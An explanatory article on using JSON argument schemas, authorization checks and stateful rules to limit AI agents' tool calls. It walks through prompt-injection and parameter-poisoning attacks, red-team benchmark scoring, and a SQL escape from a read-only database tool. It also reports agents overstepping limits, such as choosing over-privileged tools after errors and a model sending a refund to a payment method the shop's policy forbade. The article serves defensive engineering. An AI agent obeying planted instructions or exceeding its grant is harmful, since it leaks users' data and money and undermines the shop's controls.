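# Argument schemas as a safety layer for AI agents' tool calls

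## What does an argument schema check, and how can a permitted call still go too far?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by calling tools, which are functions that do things such as search a database, send an email or move money. A tool call names one function and supplies its arguments, usually in JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. An argument schema specifies, in a form that a program can check, which fields a tool accepts, which of them are required, and what type and range of values each can hold. Developers usually write it in JSON Schema, a standard vocabulary for writing schemas. A program called a validator checks each call against the schema and rejects any that does not fit.

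Schemas primarily make tool calls more reliable, since code that expects a number breaks when it gets a sentence. They also help with security, because an agent affects the outside world only through tool calls, as Shi, He and colleagues (2025) observe in *Progent*, which describes a system that checks those calls against rules. Ordinary deterministic code can check a call because it has a fixed structure, unlike the free text in which a model reasons. However, a call can fit its schema exactly and still do far more than the user wanted.

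### From request to tool call

The model itself runs nothing. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a division of labour in which the model emits a structured request and other code acts on it. With a check added, the loop goes like this:

1. The application sends the model the user's request, along with declarations of the available tools.
2. The model replies with a final answer or with a tool call.
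3. The application checks the call.
4. If the call passes, the application runs the function.
5. The application adds the result, or an error, to the conversation and sends everything back to the model, which returns the loop to step 2.

Step 3 is an addition to the basic loop. Shi and colleagues write that loop as a five-line algorithm in which the environment executes whatever call the model produces. Step 5 also matters for security, because the result of one call becomes part of the text the model uses to write the next call.

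Take an online shop whose support agent has three tools. `search_orders(filter, limit)` finds orders, `refund_order(order_id, amount)` pays money back, and `update_order(order_id, fields, mode)` changes an order's details. The mode can be `preview`, which shows a change without saving it, `apply`, which saves it if the shop's own rules permit, or `force`, which saves it and skips those rules. A declaration of the refund tool could look like this, in the format of Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of a specification for servers that offer tools to language models:

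```json
{
  "name": "refund_order",
  "description": "Refund all or part of an order.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{5}$" },
      "amount": { "type": "number", "exclusiveMinimum": 0, "maximum": 200 }
    },
    "required": ["order_id", "amount"],
    "additionalProperties": false
  }
}
```

The `pattern` line admits only `ORD-` followed by five digits, the amount must be above 0 and no higher than 200, and the last line of the schema rules out any field that the declaration does not list. Developers have plenty of room to add more: Model Context Protocol accepts any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema here, as long as the arguments as a whole form an object. Now a customer signs in and reports that the kettle in order ORD-10482 arrived broken. The model might produce this call:

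```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": { "order_id": "ORD-10482", "amount": 35 }
  }
}
```

It passes, but an amount of -35 would fail. Under the protocol, the server reports such a failure as a tool result, so the model can read the error and try again with different arguments.

### Three kinds of widening call

A call's reach is the set of records, people, money or system functions it can access or affect. A widening call uses a permitted tool, but its arguments give it more reach than the user's task needs or the user's rights allow. Each of the shop's tools can be used to make a widening call.

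| Call that the kettle complaint needs | Widening call | What has changed |
|---|---|---|
| `search_orders({"customer": "C-311"}, 5)` | `search_orders({}, 5000)` | Expanded filter: the search covers every customer |
| `refund_order("ORD-10482", 35)` | `refund_order("ORD-10483", 35)` | Swapped identifier: the order belongs to someone else |
| `update_order("ORD-10482", {"status": "returned"}, "apply")` | `update_order("ORD-10482", {"status": "returned"}, "force")` | Elevated mode: the change skips the shop's rules |

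The definition contains two limits, and a call can break one without the other. Refunding ORD-10483 exceeds the customer's rights. If the server doesn't check for this, the refund goes through, a flaw known in API security as broken object-level authorization (BOLA). Searching ten years of the customer's purchases is within the customer's rights, but a complaint about one kettle hardly calls for it. Whether `force` exceeds the customer's rights depends on whether the shop would ever let a customer skip its rules.

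A swapped identifier is hard for a schema to catch because the same call can also be correct. `refund_order("ORD-10483", 35)` is right when the owner of that order asks for it and wrong when the identifier has been swapped in for another order's. A fixed schema is the same for every user, task and moment, so it must allow or reject the call in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. Shi and colleagues make a similar point about `send_email`, which the user wants called when the task is to send Alice an update, but which could leak unread messages when the task is only to summarize them.

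### Permission to use a tool and permission to do the thing

The simplest restriction on an agent is a list of the tools it may call. OpenAI's *Function calling* guide describes an `allowed_tools` setting that confines a model to a subset of its tools. The support agent's job involves searching, refunding and updating, so its list has to include all three tools, and all three widening calls pass. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes the same gap in a payment agent, where the model can fill in any recipient once the list permits `send_money`.

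Argument constraints limit how an agent can use a tool it is allowed to call. In Progent, a rule can permit a Slack message only when the recipient is `alice`, and the system blocks every call that matches no rule.

Tool lists still block some attacks. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used *AgentDojo*, a test environment for attacks on agents, to try a filter in which the model picks the tools it needs before it reads any outside content. The filter was effective when the user's task only required reading data and the attack required writing something. But in 17% of their test cases, the tools required for the task were also sufficient for the attack, so no choice of tools could allow the task and rule out the attack.

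A second distinction, from conventional access control, is between authentication, which establishes who is acting, and authorization, which determines what that party may do. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, a survey by Zhou and Zhang (2026), adds finer terms. A permission covers a specific operation or access. A grant delegates part of the user's authority to the agent under stated conditions. An approval is an explicit confirmation, from the user or a reviewer, that permits a sensitive step or expands the grant. In the shop, signing in authenticates the customer. The complaint about the kettle amounts to a grant to refund one order, and a supervisor's click to allow an unusually large refund would be an approval.

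The sign-in does not link ORD-10482 to the customer, so some code has to look up the order's owner and compare it with the signed-in customer. If the agent connects to the order database under a single account of its own, the database cannot make that comparison, because it has no record of which customer the call is for.

The Model Context Protocol lists input validation and access control as separate duties of a server. A server can also issue handles, which are identifiers for use in later calls, such as a shopping basket number. Where callers authenticate, the protocol's advice is that "a handle is a name, not a capability". Having the handle doesn't give a caller the right to use it, so the server should check the caller's authorization every time. It should do the same for order numbers.

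### Planted instructions and plain overreach

Widening calls have two causes. One is prompt injection, in which an attacker tries to redirect the agent by planting instructions in content it reads. The attack works because a language model takes in instructions and data as one body of text and, as Debenedetti and colleagues note, has no formal way to tell them apart.

Shi and colleagues trace one such attack. A user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice, which asks for a summary of the user's recent messages on Slack. The agent looks up the user's Slack handle and reads twenty emails, one of which contains a line telling it to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent forwards the inbox and then posts the summary as requested, so the user may never notice. A blanket rule against acting on anything the agent reads would have broken the task, because the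 agent was right to follow the instructions in Alice's email, which was also outside content.

That attack uses `send_email`, which the task never required, so a tight tool list would stop it. A within-tool attack keeps the expected tool but changes one of its arguments. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks an agent to pay the recipient named in a bill, and a message from another source supplies a different account, while the tool and the amount stay the same.

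Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Right Tool, Wrong Parameters*, call this parameter poisoning. A false detail planted in a review or a transaction note can be enough, even if the text doesn't ask for any new action. In the shop, a third-party seller could attach a note to ORD-10482 falsely claiming that the order's new number is ORD-10483, which is an order the seller placed from another account. `search_orders` returns the note with the rest of the record, and the model may copy ORD-10483 into its refund call.

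The other cause is the model's own behavior. Even without an attacker, a model can leave out a filter, garble an identifier or overreach. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) found that agents often choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do, especially after a temporary failure such as a connection error. A follow-up, *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026), raises the possibility that after a failure, agents prioritize finishing the task over using the least privilege.

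Both experiments concern choices between tools, so they are only indirect evidence about arguments, but the parallel is close. When an `apply` call times out, the model gets an error message and another turn, and a retry with `force` differs from the first call by only one word.

A filter that searches incoming text for planted instructions doesn't help when the model overreaches by itself. A check on arguments applies in both cases because it examines the call itself.

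### How red-team benchmarks score an attack

Researchers use red-team benchmarks to measure how often attacks succeed. These test suites deliberately attack an agent while it does ordinary work. One of them, AgentDojo, simulates an office workspace, a Slack team, a travel agency and a bank. Each setting has working tools and a state, meaning the stored emails, bookings or transactions that the tools read and change.

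A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying the bill in a named file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. Testers plant the attack text where untrusted content would naturally appear, such as the body of an email, and the agent then works through the user's task with its tools. Afterwards, two functions inspect the state of the environment, one to determine whether the agent completed the user's task and the other to determine whether it met the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues chose code over a language model as the judge because an injection that hijacks the agent might also hijack the judge.

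The first version paired every user task with every injection task in the same setting. The banking setting has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which make 144 pairs, and the four settings together have 629. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) puts the current total at over 900.

Such a test measures the attack success rate, which is the share of attacks in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal, and utility, which is the share of legitimate tasks the agent completes. AgentDojo reports utility both without an attack (benign utility) and during one (utility under attack). Utility under attack counts a case only if the agent completes the task and avoids harmful side effects.

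Neither number means much alone. An agent that refuses to call any tool has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. Weak models can also look safe because, as Debenedetti and colleagues found, they often follow the injected instructions but fail to complete the attacker's task. A low rate applies only to the attacks that researchers have tried, so AgentDojo lets them add new ones, including attacks designed against a particular defence.

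*Agent Security Bench (ASB)* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) is a broader benchmark, with 400 attack tools and ten scenarios, including e-commerce and autonomous driving. Attacks arrive through the user's prompt, tool results, the agent's stored memory and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. ASB's scoring is coarser than AgentDojo's. An attack succeeds when the agent uses the attacker's tools, and a task counts as complete when the agent has used all the required tools. Neither score depends on the arguments, so if the support agent refunded ORD-10483 instead of ORD-10482, ASB would record a completed task and no successful attack.

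A defence can therefore do very well on ASB without checking any arguments. AgentDojo is more informative, but most of its attacks also involve a change of tool. Li and colleagues divide the pairs they used into 524 cross-tool and 85 within-tool attacks, so only about one in seven uses the expected tool. Wang and colleagues score the argument directly, counting an attack as successful when planted information causes the attacker's intended value to appear in an executed call.

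A test that compares the state before and after a call can miss an overly broad search. `search_orders({}, 5000)` gives the model thousands of strangers' orders without changing any record. The test can detect this only once the agent writes some of that data somewhere else, such as in an outgoing email.

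## What can a fixed schema rule out, and what lies beyond it?

A schema admits some of the possible calls and rejects the rest. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft of a future internet standard, likewise describes schemas as rules that mark off a set of documents. An input can fail only a rule that is present in the schema, so a schema with no rules admits every well-formed input. How far a schema limits an agent's reach therefore depends on which keywords the developer adds.

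### Keywords that limit reach

The 2026 draft is not yet ready to replace the widely used versions. *JSON Schema Validation* (Wright, Andrews and Hutton, 2020) defines most of the keywords below for the 2020-12 edition.

| Keyword | What it checks | Use in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| `enum` | The value equals one item on a list | `mode` can be `preview` or `apply` but never `force` |
| `const` | The value equals one given value | A preview-only version of the tool fixes `mode` at `preview` |
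| `minimum`, `maximum` | A number lies within bounds, which are themselves allowed | A search returns between 1 and 50 orders |
| `required` | An object contains the named fields | A search filter includes `customer` |
| `pattern` | Text matches a regular expression, a formula for the form of a string | An order number looks like `ORD-10482` |
| `additionalProperties: false` | An object has no undeclared fields | An update cannot change who owns the order |
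| `if` and `then` | An input that fits the first rule also fits the second | A cancellation comes with a reason |

Several of these keywords check less than their names suggest. A `maximum` of 50 rejects the number 5000 but admits the text `"5000"`, because a keyword for numbers passes any value that isn't a number. If the shop's code then converts the text to a number, it will fetch 5,000 orders. Adding `"type": "integer"` makes the schema reject the text too.

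The `required` keyword checks only that a field is present. A schema that requires `filter` still allows `search_orders({}, 5000)`, because an empty filter counts as present. The developer has to require `customer` inside the filter to rule out searches across all customers.

A `pattern` matches anywhere in a string unless the developer anchors it with `^` at the start and `$` at the end. Without those two characters, the shop's pattern for order numbers would accept `ORD-10482,ORD-10483`, which some servers might parse as a list.

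The `format` keyword marks strings as email addresses, dates and the like, but Wright and colleagues require validators to leave its enforcement off by default. Even a validator that enforces it checks only that an address is well formed. Validators also ignore keywords they don't recognize, so a developer who types `maxmum` instead of `maximum` gets no limit and may get no warning. Developers can catch such mistakes by testing the schema with calls it should reject.

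AWS's guidance *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs* recommends `additionalProperties: false` on every input schema and `enum` for every field with a closed set of values. It also warns against checking only what users type while trusting the arguments the model produces.

### A loose and a tight schema for the same tool

A developer in a hurry might declare the arguments of the shop's `update_order` tool like this:

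```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string" },
    "fields": { "type": "object" },
    "mode": {
      "type": "string",
      "description": "preview, apply or force. Only supervisors may use force."
    }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "fields", "mode"]
}
```

The rule about `force` is in a description, which the model reads and the validator ignores. A tighter schema turns that rule and several others into checks:

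```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_id": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^ORD-[0-9]{5}$" },
    "fields": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "status": { "enum": ["returned", "cancelled"] },
        "reason": { "enum": ["changed_mind", "duplicate", "too_late"] },
        "delivery_note": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 200 }
      },
      "minProperties": 1,
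      "additionalProperties": false,
      "if": {
        "properties": { "status": { "const": "cancelled" } },
        "required": ["status"]
      },
      "then": { "required": ["reason"] }
    },
    "mode": { "enum": ["preview", "apply"] }
  },
  "required": ["order_id", "fields", "mode"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `required` line inside `if` is easy to forget. `properties` checks only the fields that are present, so without that line an update with no `status` would also satisfy the condition, and a call that only changed the delivery note would need a reason for cancelling.

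Here is what happens to five calls under each schema:

| Arguments to `update_order` | Loose | Tight | What decides under the tight schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"ORD-10482", {"status": "returned"}, "apply"` | Pass | Pass | Nothing is wrong with it |
| `"ORD-10482", {"status": "returned"}, "force"` | Pass | Fail | `enum` on the mode |
| `"ORD-10482", {"customer": "C-402"}, "apply"` | Pass | Fail | `additionalProperties` on the fields |
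| `"ORD-10482", {"status": "cancelled"}, "apply"` | Pass | Fail | `if` and `then` |
| `"ORD-10483", {"status": "returned"}, "apply"` | Pass | Pass | No keyword applies |

The loose schema accepts everything. The tight one blocks the elevated mode, the attempt to move the order to another customer and the unexplained cancellation, but it accepts the update to a stranger's order. Blocking the cancellation is only a partial success, because the model can retry after the error with `"reason": "duplicate"`, and the call will pass whether or not the order was a duplicate.

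Caldeira (2026), in *Improving tool-call reliability with JSON Schema 2020-12*, built a similar pair of schemas for a bank's transfer tool. Transfers above $10,000 need an approval code. The loose schema states this rule only in a description, while the strict one encodes it with `if` and `then`. The test call requested $12,500 without a code. The loose schema accepted it, and the bank's ledger then refused it with the message "transfer rejected". The strict schema stopped the call earlier, with an error that named the missing field. The agent copied the code from the user's prompt, tried again and succeeded.

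The ledger enforced the rule on both routes, so neither recorded an illegal transfer. The strict schema's contribution in this demonstration was an error the agent could act on. The schema also includes its one acceptable approval code as a `const`, so anyone who can read the schema can pass the check. Caldeira points out that a production system would verify the approval on the server. A schema can require a field called `compliance_approval_code`, but it cannot establish that anyone approved the transfer.

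### Why no fixed schema is both safe and fully useful

The stranger's order got through because of a limit that applies to every fixed schema, however carefully someone writes it. Let $\text{Auth}(u,t,s)$ be the set of calls that user $u$ may make for task $t$ when the system is in state $s$. The state includes facts such as who owns each order and which refunds the shop has already paid. Let $S$ be the set of calls that a fixed schema admits. There are two things to want from $S$:

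- **Safety:** $S \subseteq \text{Auth}(u,t,s)$ for every user, task and state. The schema never admits a call that goes too far.
- **Full usefulness:** $\text{Auth}(u,t,s) \subseteq S$ for every user, task and state. The schema never blocks a legitimate call.

Suppose customer C-311 owns only ORD-10482 and customer C-402 owns only ORD-10483. Each has received a broken kettle worth 35 and is entitled to a refund. To be fully useful, $S$ must contain both `refund_order("ORD-10482", 35)` and `refund_order("ORD-10483", 35)`. But each customer has the right to make only one of these calls, so $S$ isn't safe. Removing either call blocks a legitimate refund, so no choice of $S$ is both safe and fully useful.

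More generally, the two conditions together require

$$\bigcup_{u,t,s} \text{Auth}(u,t,s) \;\subseteq\; S \;\subseteq\; \bigcap_{u,t,s} \text{Auth}(u,t,s).$$

The left side is the set of calls somebody may make at some time, and the right side is the set everybody may always make. The left side can be a subset of the right only if $\text{Auth}$ is the same set for every user, task and state. That might be true for a tool that reports the weather, but it can't be true for one that refunds orders with different owners.

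The conflict can arise even with a single user if the task changes, as the earlier `send_email` example showed. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, make the same point about `send_money`, which an agent needs to issue a refund but not to summarize an inbox. Whether a call is right also depends on the state, because a kettle should be refunded only once.

The same result holds for any schema language, however expressive, because $S$ can be any set of calls. JSON Schema makes the limit explicit. Dusseault and colleagues forbid validation keywords from accepting or rejecting an input because of "third factors", which means anything besides the schema and the input. The signed-in customer, the table of orders and the time of day are all third factors. In a later draft, they say this ban keeps validation quick and simple because the validator doesn't have to look anything up. Their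 drafts allow for a separate step that queries outside data but leave it out of the standard.

The shop could get around the result by generating a schema at sign-in instead of using a fixed one. For C-311, `order_id` would have the line `"enum": ["ORD-10482"]`, so the schema would reject the stranger's order. But to write that line, some code has to identify the customer and look up which orders they own. That lookup is object-level authorization, and the schema only stores the order IDs it returns.

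A stored result can also go out of date. The Model Context Protocol lets a server vary its list of tools according to the caller's authorization, so it allows per-customer declarations. But the list must not change as a side effect of the caller's other requests on the same connection, so a schema can't get narrower after each refund. Clients may also keep a copy of the list for a period the server sets, which is five minutes in the protocol's example. A client checking calls against its copy could therefore be relying on facts that are that old.

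### What this means for modes, amounts, identifiers and filters

The argument only rules out a perfect fixed schema. A schema can still reject a call without blocking legitimate work if no user may make that call for any task in any state. For any other call, the choice to allow or reject it trades risk against usefulness.

**Modes** are the easiest case. If no customer may ever use `force`, the schema can leave it off the list without blocking any legitimate call, and the validator will reject it even if a planted instruction leads the agent to request it. But if supervisors use the same tool and sometimes need `force`, the schema must either allow it for everyone or deny it to supervisors too. The shop could avoid this conflict by giving supervisors a separate tool with its own schema.

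**Amounts** work similarly, except that a ceiling leaves more room for wrong values. With a `maximum` of 200, a refund of 5,000 fails, but a refund of 200 for a kettle that cost 35 passes. The schema can't compare the refund with the price, which is in the order record. The ceiling does limit the loss from any one wrong call. AWS suggests enforcing some financial thresholds at a gateway in front of the tools, even though a schema could hold them, so that the business can change a threshold without redeploying the tool.

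A fixed schema does very little to limit which identifiers an agent can use. The pattern `^ORD-[0-9]{5}$` accepts 100,000 order numbers, but a customer with one order is entitled to use only one of them. A stricter pattern doesn't help, since every real order number has the right form.

An identifier can be wrong even when it belongs to the customer. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a customer returned an order bought with a credit card and demanded the refund in their own PayPal account. The shop's policy, included in the system prompt, allowed refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 still tried to send the money to PayPal. The PayPal identifier was genuine and well formed, so a schema would have accepted it. Agent-C, the paper's system, blocks the call by looking up how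 the customer paid.

**Filters** depend on how the developer represents them. If the filter is one string of free text in a query language, a schema can do little beyond limiting its length. If it is an object with named fields, a schema can require some fields and put bounds on others:

```json
"filter": {
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "customer": { "type": "string", "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{3}$" },
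    "last_days": { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 90 }
  },
  "required": ["customer"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

With this filter and a limit of 50 rows, the schema rejects the search of every customer's orders. It still accepts a search for customer C-402 on behalf of C-311, because the customer number is itself an identifier. A bad search can now reach only one customer per call instead of all customers, which is a large gain even though it doesn't solve the authorization problem.

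Because `last_days` expresses the period as a single number, the schema can enforce the 90-day limit with `maximum`. With separate start and end dates, the limit would apply to the gap between two values, which the standard keywords can't calculate. AWS uses a different kind of checker even for the simpler rule that a start date must come before its end date. Since `last_days` is optional here, the server should treat a missing value as 90. Otherwise a model could search the customer's whole history by leaving the field out.

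Free text inside an argument is harder to constrain than any of these. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an email whose body contains customer data from a different task. Every field has the right type, but the meaning of the text makes the email harmful. A developer can still narrow the surrounding fields, for instance by separating drafts from sent messages and internal recipients from external ones.

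### Rules that compare two fields of one call

A fixed schema can miss errors within a call as well as those that depend on outside facts, such as ownership or order history. For example, a refund tool might require the values of `paid_with` and `refund_to` to match. *JSON* (2017), a formal study of the data format and its schema language, translates JSON Schema into an equivalent logic and finds that this logic cannot express equality between values at two arbitrary places in a document.

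The study covers an older edition with fewer keywords. The 2026 draft allows extensions that read other parts of the input, but none of its own keywords does so. A new keyword could therefore compare two fields, but no keyword that obeys the rule about third factors could look up an order's owner.

Developers have some workarounds. If there are only three payment methods, three `if` and `then` rules can pair them up. Developers can also put both values in a two-item array and use `not` with `uniqueItems`, which requires all items to differ, so that the array passes only if its items are equal. This method follows from an example in the study.

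Comparing two fields within one call offers limited protection against an attacker. The model supplies both fields, so a model that has been given a false payment method can enter it in both. The comparison is better at catching mistakes, such as a value left over from an earlier call.

The same theory also covers how long validation takes. For schemas without references or `uniqueItems`, *JSON* gives a validation method that takes time proportional to the size of the schema times the size of the input. *Validation of Modern JSON Schema* (Attouche, Baazizi and colleagues, 2023) shows that validation is much harder in the 2020-12 edition because of dynamic references, which point to different rules depending on how the validator reached them. These references make validation PSPACE-complete, and nobody knows a fast general method for PSPACE-complete problems.

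The bad case arises when the schema itself can grow. Attouche and colleagues proved that if the schema is fixed and only the input varies, validation takes polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. A tool's schema normally stays the same from call to call, so in theory there is little reason to avoid checking. But they also found in experiments that many established validators took exponential time even on schemas without the troublesome feature. A badly written `pattern` can also take extremely long to evaluate on certain strings, so an attacker who can influence an argument could stall the server. A time limit on each validation deals with both problems.

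Working out what a schema allows is harder than checking a single call against it. A developer may want to know, for example, whether a schema admits any call with `mode` set to `force`. To find out, they can combine the schema with a second one that describes such calls and ask whether any input satisfies both. *JSON* shows that this problem is PSPACE-complete even for schemas without references and `uniqueItems`. Small tool schemas may still be easy to analyse, but no known efficient method works for every schema, and test calls cover only the cases someone thought of.

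### Limits that need memory of earlier calls

A validator checks one call at a time. If it accepts `refund_order("ORD-10482", 35)` once, it will accept the same call ten times, and the customer will receive 350 for a kettle that cost 35. A sequence of calls passes a fixed schema exactly when each call passes on its own. The schema therefore can't enforce a limit on total refunds, because whether the second refund is acceptable depends on the first.

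Lowering the ceiling on each call is a poor substitute for limiting the total. If the shop allows the agent ten calls per conversation and wants to keep the total refund to 200, the ceiling for each call would have to be 20, which would block the legitimate refund of 35. Per-search limits have the same weakness, since a hundred searches of 50 orders each expose as many records as one search of 5,000. If a tool takes a batch of refunds in one call, `maxItems` can limit how many there are, but no standard keyword can limit their total amount.

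A ceiling is more useful when combined with a limit on the number of calls. The Model Context Protocol requires servers to limit the rate of tool calls. If the agent can issue at most ten refunds an hour, each of at most 200, it can lose no more than 2,000 an hour. This limit is rough and applies to correct refunds as well as wrong ones.

A true running total needs storage that lasts between calls, which the protocol no longer provides. A release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) describes a change from servers that share a session store to servers that keep no sessions, so that any server can answer any request. The shop therefore has to record refunds in its own database. It must also check and update the total in a single step, because otherwise two servers handling refunds at the same moment could both read the old total and both approve.

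Some rules concern the order of calls. Kamath and colleagues use a retail test in which the agent must confirm a customer's identity before doing anything else. One customer, Sofia Li, asks to return a camera and gives an order number. An agent guarded by a second language model looked up the order immediately and disclosed its details. The call was well formed and was wrong only because the agent had not confirmed her identity first.

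Agent-C prevents this by recording each call's inputs and outputs, along with relevant facts from the shop's database. Before `get_order_details` can run, the record must contain a successful identity check, and the customer found by that check must own the order. The system translates such rules into logical formulas, and a solver tests whether the next call would break one. If it would, the model has to generate a different call.

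In tests on retail and airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conformed to the rules 77.4% of the time without Agent-C and 100% of the time with it. GPT-5 went from 83.7% to 100%. The perfect scores are expected, since Agent-C blocks every violation of the rules it has. How often these capable models broke the rules unaided is more informative, as is the effect on utility. Utility rose slightly with Agent-C, from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5, so at least in these tests, the checks did not reduce task completion.

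Memory also helps when the right argument is unknown at the start. To refund the person who sent money last week, an agent must first read the transaction history to find the correct recipient and amount. Sapien, a system built by Tiffany and colleagues at Google, handles this with rules written for the user's request. A rule can require the agent to call `list_transactions` first, store the result, and then allow `send_money` only to a sender and for an amount from the past week's entries.

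Tiffany and colleagues tested these rules against the worst case, an agent fully controlled by an attacker, by checking whether the rules would permit any sequence of calls that achieved the attack. The rules excluded 93–95% of attacks in AgentDojo and 62–85% in Toolathlon, a benchmark with longer tasks, where lists of permitted tools excluded about half as many. Utility stayed within a few percent of an unrestricted agent's. The comparison with tool lists doesn't show how much of the improvement came from remembering earlier calls and how much came from constraining arguments.

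## What if the argument is itself a query, a command or a file path?

The validator and the code that uses an argument interpret a mode or an amount in the same way. But a database query, a shell command, a file path or a web address is a small program in its own language. JSON represents all of these as strings, so `"type": "string"` accepts them. After the validator checks the JSON, a database, a shell or a file system interprets the text. What the call can reach depends on that second interpreter, which the schema doesn't describe.

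JSON Schema (2020) has keywords for labelling such text. `contentMediaType` names the language, and `contentSchema` can supply a schema for the contents. However, these are only notes for other software, so an argument with malformed contents is still valid. Validators must not parse the contents by default, partly because parsing untrusted text is a security risk. Like other formats, `uri` covers only syntax, so the address of an internal payroll server is as valid as that of the shop's front page.

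The `pattern` keyword does apply to the text, but it can't fully check the grammar or determine what the names refer to. SQL, the standard language for database queries, lets one query sit inside another to any depth, and classical regular expressions can't follow unlimited nesting. Even a perfect parser couldn't determine whether `orders_v2` is a plain table or a stored query that also pulls in payment details, because only the database has that information. Similarly, `/shop/notes.txt` might be a symbolic link, which is a pointer to a file somewhere else, and the ban on third factors in the draft by Dusseault and colleagues keeps a validator from checking the disk.

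### One search in three designs

The design of a tool determines how much of its reach ends up inside such a string. Take the shop's `search_orders`, which the agent needs for the complaint about the broken kettle. In the most open design, the model writes SQL:

```sql
SELECT id, status, total FROM orders
WHERE customer = 'C-311' LIMIT 5
```

Leaving out the second line of this query widens it to return every customer's orders. A schema can limit the length of the string, but that doesn't help, because the wider query is shorter. Requiring the text `WHERE customer` doesn't help much either, since SQL has many ways to write a condition that excludes nothing. Accepting a whole query does let the agent answer any question that the data can answer, such as which products the customer returned within a month of delivery.

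In a structured design, the model fills in a list of conditions, and the server turns them into SQL:

```json
"filter": {
  "type": "array",
  "maxItems": 4,
  "items": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "field": { "enum": ["customer", "status", "placed_on"] },
      "op": { "enum": ["eq", "gte", "lte"] },
      "value": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 40 }
    },
    "required": ["field", "op", "value"],
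    "additionalProperties": false
  },
  "contains": {
    "properties": {
      "field": { "const": "customer" },
      "op": { "const": "eq" },
      "value": { "pattern": "^C-[0-9]{3}$" }
    }
  }
}
```

The `contains` keyword requires at least one item in the list to match the rule below it, so every search must name one customer. This limits the search to that customer only if the server returns only orders that meet every condition. If the developer later adds a way to join conditions with "or", a search for orders that belong to C-311 or have the status `returned` would satisfy the schema but return every customer's returned orders.

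The list of fields matters as much as the list of operators. tl;dr sec, a security newsletter, summarizes research on web applications in which developers let a database library decide which fields a filter could use. The library prevented malformed queries, but callers could still filter on hidden fields. If the shop kept a secret fraud score on each order, for example, an agent could search for scores above 50, then above 75, and work out the score from whether the order came back. The `enum` on `field` prevents this by leaving the score out of the fields an agent can filter on.

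Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (2026) describes a commercial system along these lines. The developer lists the tables the agent can use and the fields each role can access. The agent works through seven general tools, such as `read_records`, and a query builder always turns the same request into the same SQL. Microsoft deliberately chose not to let the model write SQL because, it says, models are most likely to make subtle errors in complex queries. It acknowledges that users often most want help with those queries. How much a structured tool restricts the agent also depends on its configuration, and Microsoft's own quick-start example gives anonymous callers every permission on a table of customers.

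The narrowest design is a named query. The developer writes the SQL in advance and leaves numbered gaps for the values:

```sql
SELECT id, status, total FROM orders
WHERE customer = $1 AND placed_on >= CURRENT_DATE - $2::int
LIMIT 50
```

The model now calls `recent_orders(customer, last_days)` and supplies two values. The database parses the SQL statement before it receives the values and treats them only as data, so a value cannot add a condition or start a second statement. This prevents SQL injection, in which text meant as a value changes the query around it. Google's Model Context Protocol Toolbox, a server for connecting agents to databases, supports this design and lets developers restrict each value to a range or a list of allowed entries. According to its documentation, tools that run arbitrary SQL are generally safe only while a developer is involved and are highly dangerous in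 production.

A numbered placeholder can hold a value but not the name of a table or column. For queries where the name has to vary, the Toolbox offers template parameters, which it pastes into the statement before the database parses it. The documentation warns that this brings back the risk of injection and recommends a list of allowed values. A short `enum` of table names works well for this.

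| | Raw SQL | Structured filter | Named query |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a schema can bound | Length and rough features of the text | Fields, operators, number of conditions, a required customer | The type and range of every value |
| What settles the rest of the reach | The permissions of the database account | The server's query builder and its configuration | The SQL that the developer wrote |
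| What the user loses | Nothing | Calculations and combinations that the filter can't express | Any question for which nobody wrote a query |

A named query for recent orders can't show which products a customer returned within a month of delivery. The developer can add another query for that, but each tool's definition takes up space in the text the model works from. Microsoft gives this as its reason for keeping to a small, fixed set of tools. Even the named query accepts C-402 in place of C-311.

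A support agent that answers the same dozen questions loses little by using named queries, so they are the obvious choice. Raw SQL makes more sense for an analyst who explores a copy of the data and reads each query before it runs.

### "Read-only" database tools that could write

Many published tools take raw SQL and rely on a check elsewhere to limit it. Datadog Security Labs' *MCP vulnerability case study* (2025) examines one such tool, in Anthropic's reference server for the PostgreSQL database. The tool took a query as a single string, and the server ran it inside a read-only transaction, which prevents changes to data until the transaction ends.

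The flaw was that the database library accepted several statements in one string. The first statement could close the transaction, and anything after it ran without the transaction's restriction. An attacker only had to get the agent to pass on such a string, either by asking a chatbot directly or by planting an instruction for the agent to read. No type or length limit on the argument would have prevented this.

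The fixed server sends the text as a prepared statement, which the database accepts only if it contains a single statement, and closes the connection after every call. Before the fix, calls shared connections, so one caller could change a setting, such as the query time limit, and make the next caller's queries fail. A read-only account would have protected the data but wouldn't have prevented this interference.

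Anthropic fixed the source code in May 2025 and retired the project on the same day, without releasing the corrected package. When Datadog Security Labs published its findings that August, people were still downloading the flawed version about 21,000 times a week.

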